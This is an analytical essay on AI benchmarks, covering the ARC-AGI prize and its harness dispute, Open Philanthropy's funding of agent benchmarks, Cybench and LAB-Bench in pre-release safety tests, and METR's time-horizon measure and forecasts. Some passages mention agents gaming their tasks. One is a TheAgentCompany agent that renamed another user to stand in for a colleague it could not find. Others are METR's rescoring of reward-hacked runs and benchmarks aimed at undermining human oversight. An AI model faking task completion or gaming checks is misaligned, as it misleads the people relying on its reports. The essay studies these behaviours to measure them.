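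When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score by July was 7.78%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can do. The organisers kept theirs minimal because an engineer can write a strategy for the games into a harness, and the score then measures the engineer's work instead of the model's ability. They had seen one harness raise Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1% on a variant of one game but leave it at 0 on another game.

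OpenAI thought the minimal standard harness, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, was unfair. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports the effect of letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense its history when it grew too long. In September, ARC Prize tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of about $475 a game, and 99.9% with OpenAI's settings, at about $340 a game. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

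EconoTimes (2026) pointed out that OpenAI led its announcement with the 99.9% score. That choice was self-serving but defensible, because the settings contain no strategy for these games and human players can also remember what they were thinking a move ago. The standard harness is more useful for comparing companies under the same conditions. Claude Fable 5.2 led on that harness in December with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

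Scores on the 25 public games mean much less. NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that its agent system had raised Claude Opus 5's score on them from about 30% to 100%, and presented this as proof that the system's design was general-purpose. The organisers had already released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

Contest entries finally passed 85% in 2026, when they still had to run offline on limited hardware. Faisal reports that four teams did so on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%. The startup Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, but its $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

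### Whether the prize redirected research

The prize changed what some people worked on. Chollet and his co-organisers wrote in 2024 that they knew of at least seven organisations with more than $1 million in funding that were trying to solve ARC, and that some startups had changed their plans to do so. They named Tufa Labs, which won two years later, among them. Paper submissions rose from 47 in 2024 to 90 in 2025 and 708 in 2026. After MindsAI withheld its method, the organisers tightened the open-source rule. From 2025, teams had to publish before they received their final scores, and MindsAI published its entry that year.

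The number of contestants is weaker evidence. The 2020 contest offered $20,000 and attracted 913 teams, while the 2024 prize offered over $1 million and attracted 1,430. Many people would have worked on the puzzles for very little money. Vakde, for one, chose ARC because he considers learning from few examples the most important problem in AI and the puzzles a cheap way to study it.

Test-time training is the idea the prize is most likely to have spread, but Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman of MindsAI were already using it on ARC in 2023, before the prize existed. The prize gave other teams a reason to reinvent it and publish the results. When the organisers launched ARC-AGI-2, they said that prize-winning researchers had introduced "innovations now adopted across the AI industry", but didn't name any. Three months earlier, they had predicted in their own report that companies would need a couple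 of years to build test-time training into products.

Reasoning models matter far more to the steering claim, and the prize does not seem to have prompted their development. Researchers discovered in 2022 that language models do better when prompted to reason step by step. Chollet recalled that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had hinted in June 2023 at research on searching through possible solutions. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper traces OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, from the 2022 discovery through internal projects at the company, and does not mention ARC as a cause. OpenAI showed a preview of o1 in 2024 while the first ARC Prize was still running, too soon for the contest to have prompted it. The change did show up in ARC scores, and the organisers helped OpenAI advertise it by presenting o3's scores in person at the company's launch event.

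Contestants also kept using language models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the two public leaderboards in 2026. The system runs several copies of an open language model as coding agents that write and test programs. The model has 176 billion parameters and was compressed to fit the contest hardware. Tufa Labs won a mid-year prize with a smaller open model that played the games by writing code. The team told ARC Prize that its gains came from better base models and from letting the model see images, and that hand-made tools had made the results worse. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. That score would have won the year before, but it was far behind the leaders.

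Four large companies (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI) reported ARC scores when they released models in 2025. They raised those scores with methods they were already pursuing: longer reasoning, more computing power and probably training data that resembled the puzzles. The organisers said in 2024 that several large corporate laboratories had started internal efforts on ARC, so it may have influenced their research in ways outsiders cannot see. The visible shift in research was modest and occurred among independent researchers, academics and startups. The prize probably contributed to faster AI progress more by publicising what reasoning models could do than by changing the direction of research.

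### Replacing each version

The organisers value ARC as a way to detect advances in AI as well as a prize. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper claims that the first version was the only benchmark at the time to identify precisely when leading models began to reason about unfamiliar problems. Scores did rise sharply within a year, from 5% for GPT-4o to 18% for the o1 preview and 75.7% for the o3 preview. But "only" is too strong, because o3 also scored much higher than earlier models on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, on the day it was announced.

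The organisers also argue that they learned something from each version. The first showed that training larger models on more text would not be enough without some way of adapting to a new problem. From the second, they concluded that reasoning models do well where they have plenty of background knowledge and a way to check their answers, and that a private test set offers little protection if it resembles the public one. The harness dispute over the third showed how much a score can depend on what a model is allowed to keep in memory.

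Critics answer that an organisation that writes a new test whenever AI passes the old one is changing the goal. The charge is unfair when it concerns AGI itself, since the organisers had said before o3 that solving ARC would not amount to AGI. It is stronger when it concerns how they use low scores. They built ARC-AGI-2 partly by removing puzzles that programs had solved and adding ones that reasoning models failed. A score of 4% on such a test shows that people can still find things that AI does badly, which is worth knowing, but it cannot show that AI lacks some basic ingredient of intelligence. Scores then rose quickly, which suggests that AI often did not lack such an ingredient.

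The foundation aims to measure whatever gap remains between AI and people, and it accepts that this target moves. Chollet wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That is a clear stopping rule, though it depends on how inventive the test makers are. In January 2026 he and his colleagues still regarded machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" as science fiction. By December, Faisal reports, the organisers were citing AI proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis as evidence that AI could work through open problems once someone had stated them formally. Their next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will test whether AI can come up with new ideas. If companies treat it as they treated the first three, they will try to raise their scores on that ability.

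## Open Philanthropy's $25 million for benchmarks of AI agents

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, began paying for benchmarks. The ARC Prize's founders wanted to speed up AI research, whereas Open Philanthropy's staff hoped that better tests would give earlier warning of dangerous AI, and accepted some acceleration as a side effect. They had awarded $25 million by the time the programme closed in July 2024. The programme is unusually well documented because the person in charge asked 47 people beforehand whether it would do harm, and then published the results.

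### The disagreement behind the call

Open Philanthropy began the programme with a call for proposals that described a dispute among experts. Some expected AI agents to outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years. Others thought narrow benchmarks and anecdotes had hugely exaggerated what language models could do, and expected agents to have a modest effect on a few industries. Sensible safety rules would look very different depending on who was right.

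Existing benchmarks couldn't settle this, because the two camps could agree about the scores and still disagree about the danger. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, sceptical and worried experts made the same predictions about scores on popular tests such as MMLU. Most tests at the time consisted of self-contained questions. The few that tested agents used games or small tasks, such as finding a fact on a website, and even a perfect score on those would have been little evidence that an agent could do an accountant's job.

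Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks on which a high score would make sceptics take seriously the possibility of mass automation or catastrophe, and a low score would make worried experts less worried for the time being. Applicants had to build a set of tasks in which an agent pursues a goal by acting on something outside itself, such as a computer or the internet, and run at least one agent on them. Academics, nonprofits and independent researchers could apply, and so could companies if they spent the money only on the project. Grants were to range from $300,000 to $3 million and last six months to two years.

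Open Philanthropy excluded tests of whether agents refuse harmful requests, as well as tests of their alignment, values, ethics or fairness. These exclusions ruled out honesty benchmarks like those Duan had proposed. The funder wanted to know how competent an agent is when it doesn't refuse. Developers who trained towards a benchmark from this programme would get a more capable agent, but not necessarily a safer one.

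Projects mainly meant to build better agents were also ineligible, as were wider studies such as expert surveys and randomised trials. Open Philanthropy ran a companion call for wider studies of what language models would do in the real world, and awarded $2 million in grants before closing it in May 2024.

### Construct validity, consequential tasks and a continuous scale

Open Philanthropy judged proposals mainly on three properties, one of which was construct validity, or how well a test measures what it is said to measure. The funder's example was a survey that measures well-being by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, which fails if unhappy people say they are satisfied. Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks to measure how much agents would soon affect the real world. A chess rating is a poor measure of that because nobody knows what it implies about office work, so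 the funder preferred tasks from real professions. Slides from a webinar for applicants, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs* (RFPs are requests for proposals), gave WebShop as a positive example. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and it also measured whether an agent's skill carried over from the simulation to reality.

The hardest tasks also had to be consequential, meaning that it would matter a great deal if an AI system could do them. The funder's normal standard was that these tasks should take a typical expert in a well-paid profession at least a few hours. As an extreme example, it cited a suggestion by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to tell an AI system to make a million dollars.

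On a continuous scale, scores rise gradually as models improve. Scores on several earlier benchmarks had jumped from below 10% to above 50% in a short time, which gives little warning. Open Philanthropy suggested giving partial credit, or including tasks of every size, from changing one feature of a small program to reorganising a large one. It said it was unsure how to do this in practice.

In exchange, applicants could give up low cost, objective scoring, exact repeatability and a large number of tasks. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund a benchmark of only ten or twenty tasks, even if each task cost thousands of dollars to run and needed a human judge.

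Those concessions could have made the benchmarks harder to train on, because slow, expensive tasks with human judges are poorly suited to reinforcement learning. A continuous scale helps forecasters but also makes reinforcement learning easier. Cybench and TheAgentCompany, two prominent benchmarks from the programme, instead used automatic scoring and were published online in full, which made them easy to train on.

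### Cotra's survey

Ajeya Cotra, who led the call, expected it to shorten the time until superhuman AI. She thought better measurements might reveal commercial uses and so attract investment, or help researchers improve their designs and training methods faster. But she believed the benefits were larger. If very powerful AI was close, the benchmarks would help convince people of it and make it possible to require precautions once a model reached a given level of capability.

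She also worried about the "unilateralist's curse": when many people could each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic of them can make it happen even if the rest are right to hold back. To find out whether she was an outlier, Cotra wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). Thirty replied by the September 2023 deadline or soon enough afterward for her to count them. Asked for their overall view of the call, 11 were positive, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea, one leaned negative, and none chose the firmest negative answer.

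Their first instincts were less favourable. Sixteen liked the idea, 11 felt torn, and the other three either disliked it or had no strong instinct. Eight people let Cotra publish their ratings, including how independent they thought their views were, where a 5 means a well-developed view of their own.

| Respondent | First instinct | Independence | Overall view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Liked it | 5 | Positive |
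| Jonathan Uesato | Liked it | 5 | Positive |
| Evan Hubinger | Liked it | 4 | Lean positive |
| Buck Shlegeris | Liked it | 3 | Lean positive |
| Oliver Habryka | Torn | 5 | Lean positive |
| Adam Gleave | Torn | 4 | Lean positive |
| Michael Aird | Torn | 3 | Lean positive |
| Nate Soares | Torn | 5 | No idea |

Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted the benefits more than he feared the speed-up. He thought there was a good chance that capability evaluations would miss the real problems and create a false sense of security. Even an accurate warning might be useless, because nobody had a workable plan for responding to it. He expected developers either to carry on into disaster or to realise they were in deep trouble and slow down drastically. He would have preferred the effort to go directly into hard limits on AI capabilities and into alternative approaches. He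 wrote that evaluations could help enforce such limits, but he didn't expect people to use them that way.

Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said his answer depended on how much advanced agent research the call would fund or encourage. He said spending $5 million to train leading models on a variety of games seemed bad, but training runs costing less than about $1 million were probably fine. The published call largely met his concern about direct funding, since it excluded projects mainly meant to improve agents. It could do much less about what others would build once the benchmarks existed.

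Uesato was firmly in favour, but he was even more confident about tests of specifically dangerous capabilities, which he considered less likely to advance AI in general. Kokotajlo was also positive, though he thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time.

One critic objected that an independent party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra had considerable influence over funding in the field, she had picked the respondents herself, and the replies weren't anonymous. Her request opened with the words "I want to launch" and went on to say that she thought the benefits outweighed the harm. One of the respondents was her husband, Paul Christiano, who has argued publicly for sharing information about capabilities. (Because of the marriage, Cotra told respondents that ARC Evals, the testing group that became METR, could not apply.)

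These are serious faults, and most would tend to push the answers in Cotra's favour, though she did try to include people from different schools of thought and invited respondents to name any she had missed. The low response rate did not decide the result, since 25 of the 47 people would still have been in favour if all 17 who didn't reply had opposed the call. A different choice of 47 people could have changed it, though. The survey is decent evidence that Cotra was not alone among people who worry about AI, which is what she wanted to check. It is weak evidence about how much the benchmarks would speed up AI, because the respondents were guessing too.

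### Grants to people who also build agents

Much of the money went to universities. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,937,000 for a cybersecurity benchmark by Percy Liang's group at Stanford. Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, records another $2,077,350 for a test of cyber operations (*New York University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*). Open Philanthropy supported Arvind Narayanan at Princeton with $863,143 for a benchmark of AI research skills. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Software Engineering Benchmark* records $739,866 for Koushik Sen's team.

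A critic of two other grants pointed out that the professors who received them also develop agents. Good Ventures' *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark* records $1,045,620 for Karthik Narasimhan to test agents on software engineering. Narasimhan had described his goal as building intelligent agents. At Carnegie Mellon, Graham Neubig received $547,452 from Open Philanthropy to test agents on web-based tasks that software engineers, managers and accountants do. Neubig had co-founded All Hands AI, which makes the open-source programming agent OpenHands, first called OpenDevin.

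Open Philanthropy had expected some overlap between measuring agents and building them. Max Nadeau, who worked on the call, said in the webinar that grantees would have to put some effort into building a capable agent, because tests of a poorly built one would underestimate what existing models can do. He expected most of the work to go into measurement.

One person replied to the critic that it can be right to fund the useful part of someone's work even if the rest is harmful. They considered benchmarks a fairly safe case, since a funder can easily see whether it got what it paid for, and the grant might even draw the researcher's attention away from building agents. They also thought "advancing capabilities" was too crude a label, because some capability research is very beneficial. On acceleration, they argued that developers without these benchmarks would probably aim at others that were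 just as good, while the public would gain information it could not get elsewhere. They were still mildly sceptical of the grants, mainly because such projects often disappoint. Someone else thought the money would be well spent if it drew about ten more people into AI safety within a year, but not if it drew only one.

The argument that developers already had substitutes for these benchmarks conflicts with Open Philanthropy's reason for funding them. It believed that almost nobody else was measuring difficult, open-ended work. If that was true, developers didn't already have equally good targets. Such targets were scarcer in accounting than in programming, where Narasimhan had already helped create SWE-bench, which became a training target. His record suggests that he was well qualified to build an influential benchmark, and also that developers might train on whatever he built.

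Neubig, at Carnegie Mellon, seems to have kept working on agents after the grant. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), on which he is the last author, acknowledges Open Philanthropy's support. Its main experiments used OpenHands, his company's software. With GPT-4o as the model, OpenHands completed 8.6% of the tasks and a rival system completed 4.0%. OpenHands was a reasonable choice, since it was freely available and could browse the web and write code. But the researchers described their results as a baseline for developing better models and agent software, so measurement and development were hard to separate in this project.

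### Cybench and LAB-Bench in safety tests

Open Philanthropy also funded *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), which came from the Stanford group and has Liang as a co-author. The benchmark consists of 40 challenges from professional hacking competitions. In each, the agent gets some files and often access to a deliberately insecure server, and has to exploit a weakness to obtain a secret string called a flag. In one, the login details are in a file and the check on the one-time password has a bug. A program compares the agent's answer with the correct flag.

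The researchers ranked the challenges by how long the fastest human team had needed in the original competition, from two minutes to almost 25 hours. They also split each challenge into smaller questions so that an agent could earn partial credit. This was a sensible way to build the continuous scale the funder wanted. In the first tests, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven of the 40 challenges (17.5%) without the smaller questions to guide it. Without that guidance, no model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

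LAB-Bench tests biology skills such as interpreting figures, correcting failed laboratory procedures and planning the cloning of genes. Coefficient Giving says that LAB-Bench and Cybench came out of the 2023 call and that the American and British governments' AI safety institutes used both to test models before release. The institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) and OpenAI's o1. The biology tests for o1 included LAB-Bench.

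Companies also run the programme's benchmarks. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports scores on Cybench and three parts of LAB-Bench in a section on abilities that could help people make weapons or attack computer systems. Grok 4.1 matched the human baseline of 79% at correcting laboratory procedures, but scored 34% on questions about figures, compared with 77% for people. In response to the model's chemistry and biology results as a whole, xAI added filters that block requests for restricted knowledge. This is the clearest sign that the programme's benchmarks contributed to a safeguard, although xAI also relied on several other tests.

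The same document contains a small hint about commercial pressure. xAI reported that Grok 4.1 solved 39% of the Cybench challenges, slightly fewer than Grok 4's 43%. A company would be more reluctant to report a fall on a benchmark it used for advertising. Developers have less reason to pursue a high score when it is a sign of danger, though they may still want the skill itself to sell security products.

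By April 2026 Cybench was no longer useful for telling the leading models apart. Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 challenges on Claude Mythos Preview, which solved every one in all ten attempts. The company concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about the best models. Contamination could explain some of this improvement. Zhang and colleagues had chosen recent challenges to reduce that risk, but by 2026 the challenges and detailed explanations of how to solve them had been online for years. Contamination can't explain all of the improvement, because the model also found previously unknown weaknesses in real software. Anthropic restricted access to the model because of its skill at hacking, and by then was relying mainly on tests with real software.

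Open Philanthropy had hoped that a low score would reassure worried experts for a while. Cybench's first results could have offered that reassurance, but the benchmark was saturated less than two years later. The funder did get a gradual scale, but only a short warning.

It is much harder to tell whether Cybench helped cause this progress. Zhang and colleagues conceded that publishing it "may accelerate development of stronger cybersecurity agents". They released it anyway because defenders can use such agents to find weaknesses before attackers do, governments needed evidence, and similar tools were already public. One suggestion in the webinar slides was to withhold some benchmarks to reduce the risk. Withholding Cybench would have made it harder to train on, but outside researchers couldn't have run it or checked the results. Developers would also still have had plenty of similar challenges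 to train on, since new hacking competitions take place every year.

### TheAgentCompany and office work

TheAgentCompany is more relevant to the original dispute over jobs. It simulates a small software firm with its own websites and chat system, in which other language models play the agent's colleagues. Twenty people spent about 3,000 hours writing the 175 tasks, which cover programming, project management, finance, personnel and administration. Each task has several checkpoints worth points. Half the score depends on the share of points the agent earns, and the agent gets the other half only if it completes the task, so an agent that earns six of eight points scores 37.5%.

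In the updated results, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks. Agents did better at programming than at administration or finance, though many people would find programming harder. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because prominent programming benchmarks have shaped how companies develop models, and partly because so much code is publicly available to train on. If they are right about the benchmarks, a prominent test of office work could lead companies to develop models for that work too. Their explanation is a hypothesis, and their experiment can't separate the effects of benchmarks and training data.

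Their list of failures shows that one measurement can serve two purposes. Some agents got stuck because they couldn't close a pop-up window, which is useful for a developer to know. Another agent couldn't find the colleague it was supposed to ask, so it gave a different user that colleague's name. That matters both to developers and to anyone deciding how much to trust an agent with a company's systems.

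The benchmark has clear limits as a way to settle the argument about automation. The researchers didn't have the resources to test human professionals on the tasks, and they kept most tasks fairly straightforward so that software could grade them. They warn against drawing conclusions about whole occupations from the scores. *TheMCPCompany* (2025), by other researchers, builds a new benchmark on the simulated firm to test agents that have a much larger set of tools. This shows that the work has been useful for research, but not whether companies have trained on the tasks.

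### The narrower call of 2025

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy opened a second call for new benchmarks, research on how to evaluate AI, and ways for outsiders to test companies' models. *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* lists grants of $200,000 to $5 million and a deadline of 1 April. Experts still disagreed sharply about what language models would be able to do, so the first round had not produced the agreement it was meant to encourage.

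Benchmarks now had to measure abilities directly relevant to a global catastrophe. Coefficient Giving listed cyberattacks, AI research, mastering unfamiliar hostile environments and undermining human oversight. It preferred tests of a specific danger to tests of the general skills behind it, so it would favor a test of cyberattacks over a test of programming. A benchmark like TheAgentCompany would have been unlikely to qualify. Uesato had drawn the same distinction in the survey. Favoring tests of specific dangers should reduce acceleration somewhat, because fewer companies want to sell agents that can escape oversight than agents that can do accounting.

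The funder also wanted harder tasks because some existing tests were nearing saturation. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, had already reached human level in two of LAB-Bench's five categories. The funder asked for tasks that would challenge the world's best experts, preferably for days, so that a high score would be strong evidence of danger. A continuous scale, previously one of the three main criteria, became a bonus. *LABBench2* (2026), a successor to LAB-Bench, was also made harder. It replaces multiple-choice questions with open answers and more realistic tasks, and every model tested scored lower on it than on LAB-Bench.

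Coefficient Giving asked benchmark makers to keep a representative private test set and compare scores on it with scores on the public tasks. It also invited work on how to publish results without turning dangerous capabilities into targets for developers. This problem is hardest for AI research, which the funder put on the list because a system that could do it might make AI advance faster than society can adapt. The funder also noted that companies have strong financial reasons to build such a system.

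## METR's task-completion time horizon and how it is calculated

METR shares Open Philanthropy's worry about AI systems that can do AI research, and wants advance warning of them. In March 2025 it introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI system is expected to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's chart of time horizons is now one of the best-known charts of AI progress, and some people think it has helped to drive investment.

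### Why METR wanted a measure for forecasting

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) lists among the group's aims better predictors of capabilities that could lead to loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Ordinary benchmarks are poor predictors because they saturate, as Cybench did in less than two years, and then stop measuring further progress. Their scores are also hard to interpret, because nobody knows what a rise from 40% to 60% on a set of programming problems implies about running a research project. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) said they introduced the time horizon because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores is unclear.

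People outside the field can understand a measure in hours of human work. The measure also has no upper limit, so one chart can include both GPT-2, from 2019, and models from 2026.

Measuring the horizon in hours also lets forecasters guess how long it would be when AI becomes dangerous. According to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a sceptical essay about the measure, METR suggested that substantially automating AI research might require a horizon of tens of hours, and catastrophic harm to society a horizon of one month. The essay doubts that "horizon" describes anything coherent. Its author could not think of a sense in which the achievements of Isaac Newton or James Watt reflected the time horizon of their minds. This is a fair objection to treating the horizon as a general measure of intelligence or agency, but a forecaster only needs a number that rises steadily and has some connection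 with the ability to do research.

### Timing people, running the AI and fitting the curve

METR starts with tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the second version of the test, has 228 such tasks. In METR's guide to the statistics (2026), Alexander Barry divides them into 66 very short tasks, some of which take a person about a second; 157 longer ones, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity; and five optimisation problems from AI research. METR has published about 15% of the tasks, with a request not to train on them, and keeps the rest private.

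METR then pays people to do the tasks and times them. They are professionals in the relevant field with about five years' experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one slow person from dominating the result. If three people take 30, 60 and 240 minutes, the geometric mean is about 76 minutes, while the ordinary average is 110. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the typical number of human attempts at about four per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and used an expert's estimate instead.

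Next, an AI agent attempts each task, usually six or eight times. Before these runs, METR adjusts the software around the model using a separate, smaller set of tasks. Afterwards, its staff check for reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit without doing the task, and rescore any runs where they find it.

METR now has a success rate for the model on every task. The results are scattered, but models usually pass tasks that take people a few seconds and usually fail the longest ones. METR fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, to these results. It measures human time on a logarithmic scale, so that going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty. The formula for the curve is

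predicted success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(s × d))

where e is about 2.718, d is the number of doublings it takes to get from the model's horizon to the length of the task, and s is the slope, which controls how quickly success falls with each doubling. For tasks shorter than the horizon, d is negative. For a task exactly as long as the horizon, d is zero and the formula gives one half.

METR's software finds the horizon and slope that make the model's passes and failures most likely. METR gives less weight to tasks that are variants of each other, so a family of nine variants counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

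Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. (METR writes the formula with natural logarithms, in which this slope would be about 0.87.) A four-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so d is 2, e^1.2 is about 3.3, and predicted success is 1 ÷ 4.3, or about 23%. For the 80% horizon, e^(0.6 × d) must equal one quarter, which makes d about −2.3. Halving 60 minutes 2.3 times gives about 12 minutes, and the model should fail one in five tasks of that length. It should also pass about one in seven eight-hour tasks.

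The 80% horizon is calculated from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so it isn't a separate measurement. In a METR (2026) note on the measure's limitations, Thomas Kwa explains that a model that improves only on tasks it seldom solves can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the better results on hard tasks make the whole curve shallower. Kwa calls the 80% figure "kind of an afterthought/robustness check".

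### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

In the March 2025 paper, the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The table gives later estimates on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. The first five come from METR's January 2026 release. METR slightly lowered some of the recent ones in March after correcting a statistical mistake. The last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

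| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

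The doubling time depends on where the trend line begins. On these tasks, METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, but still about seven months for the trend since 2019.

The confidence intervals widened as models' time horizons approached the length of the longest tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A time horizon has no upper limit, but METR can measure it only with tasks that are long enough, and its task set was nearly saturated little more than a year after the first paper.

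METR therefore built harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on 20 November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. If a horizon of tens of hours were enough to automate AI research, these models would be close to it. Models did much worse when the work required judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

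Choosing what to test is a large part of AI research, so these failures matter for the forecast METR cares about most. They may not last, since Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks as well. Newsroom America describes a heavily redacted METR study from earlier that month, which concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. This suggests that AI can speed up research a good deal before it can choose the research questions.

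### How an extrapolation works

To extend the trend, a forecaster doubles the latest horizon once for every doubling time that passes. The three doubling times below give very different forecasts from a starting horizon of 27 hours in November 2026.

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (the March 2025 paper) | 89 hours | 290 hours |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 190 hours | 1,300 hours |
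| 3.6 months (the November 2026 update) | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |

At the slowest rate, the time horizon would reach about seven working weeks by late 2028, and at the fastest, well over a working year. Errors in the starting point matter less. If the true horizon today were a tenth of METR's figure, models would reach any given task length 3.3 doublings later, a delay of one year at the fastest rate and almost two at the slowest.

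*METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January release, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of companies' computing and they could no longer increase it so fast. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months still equals tenfold growth a year.

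Ajeya Cotra, who ran Open Philanthropy's benchmark programme and now works at METR, published a forecast of this kind in January 2026, when the best horizon was about five hours. At slightly less than two doublings a year, it would have reached somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but Cotra raised her median to 24 hours because growth seemed to be speeding up. Within weeks METR measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and in March she wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. In November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to her original median but comes from a different set of tasks, so it doesn't show that her January forecast was right.

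Past data don't determine which curve to extend. The LessWrong post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable statistical models to the January data, and they describe the past equally well but disagree strongly about the future. METR defends its straight line on a logarithmic chart on the grounds that, up to March 2025, it fitted far better than either steady growth or growth that heads towards infinity. METR also rejects an S-shaped trend, because horizons have shown no sign of slowing and a levelling-off point estimated from the early part of such a curve could land almost anywhere. These are good reasons to draw METR's line through past results, but they provide little evidence about the next two years.

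Using a time horizon to predict when AI research will be automated requires further assumptions. In February 2026, a simple model by Kwa predicted that AI would be doing 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. The model appears in METR's *Notes*, a collection of its rougher work.

### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. AI agents are usually several times faster when they succeed. A model with that horizon may have a much higher or lower than even chance of completing a particular two-hour task. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, when its measured horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 passed about a third of them every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

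A long task, in METR's sense, can't be split into short, independent ones. An example is repairing a complicated program where each fix exposes a new fault that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than a long one, because a thousand people could each solve one problem.

The people METR timed had never seen the code. A two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone familiar with the project might need much less time. Most of the tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day's work in any given office.

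A 50% success rate is also a low standard for many uses. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because estimating one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate.

### Whether the tasks resemble real work

Critics first object that the tasks are unlike most professional work, because a program can mark them and a stranger can start them without asking questions. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the best-known critique, objects to how freely people cite the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce.

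METR concedes much of this. In its original paper, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their results as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR also found that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems that passed the tests.

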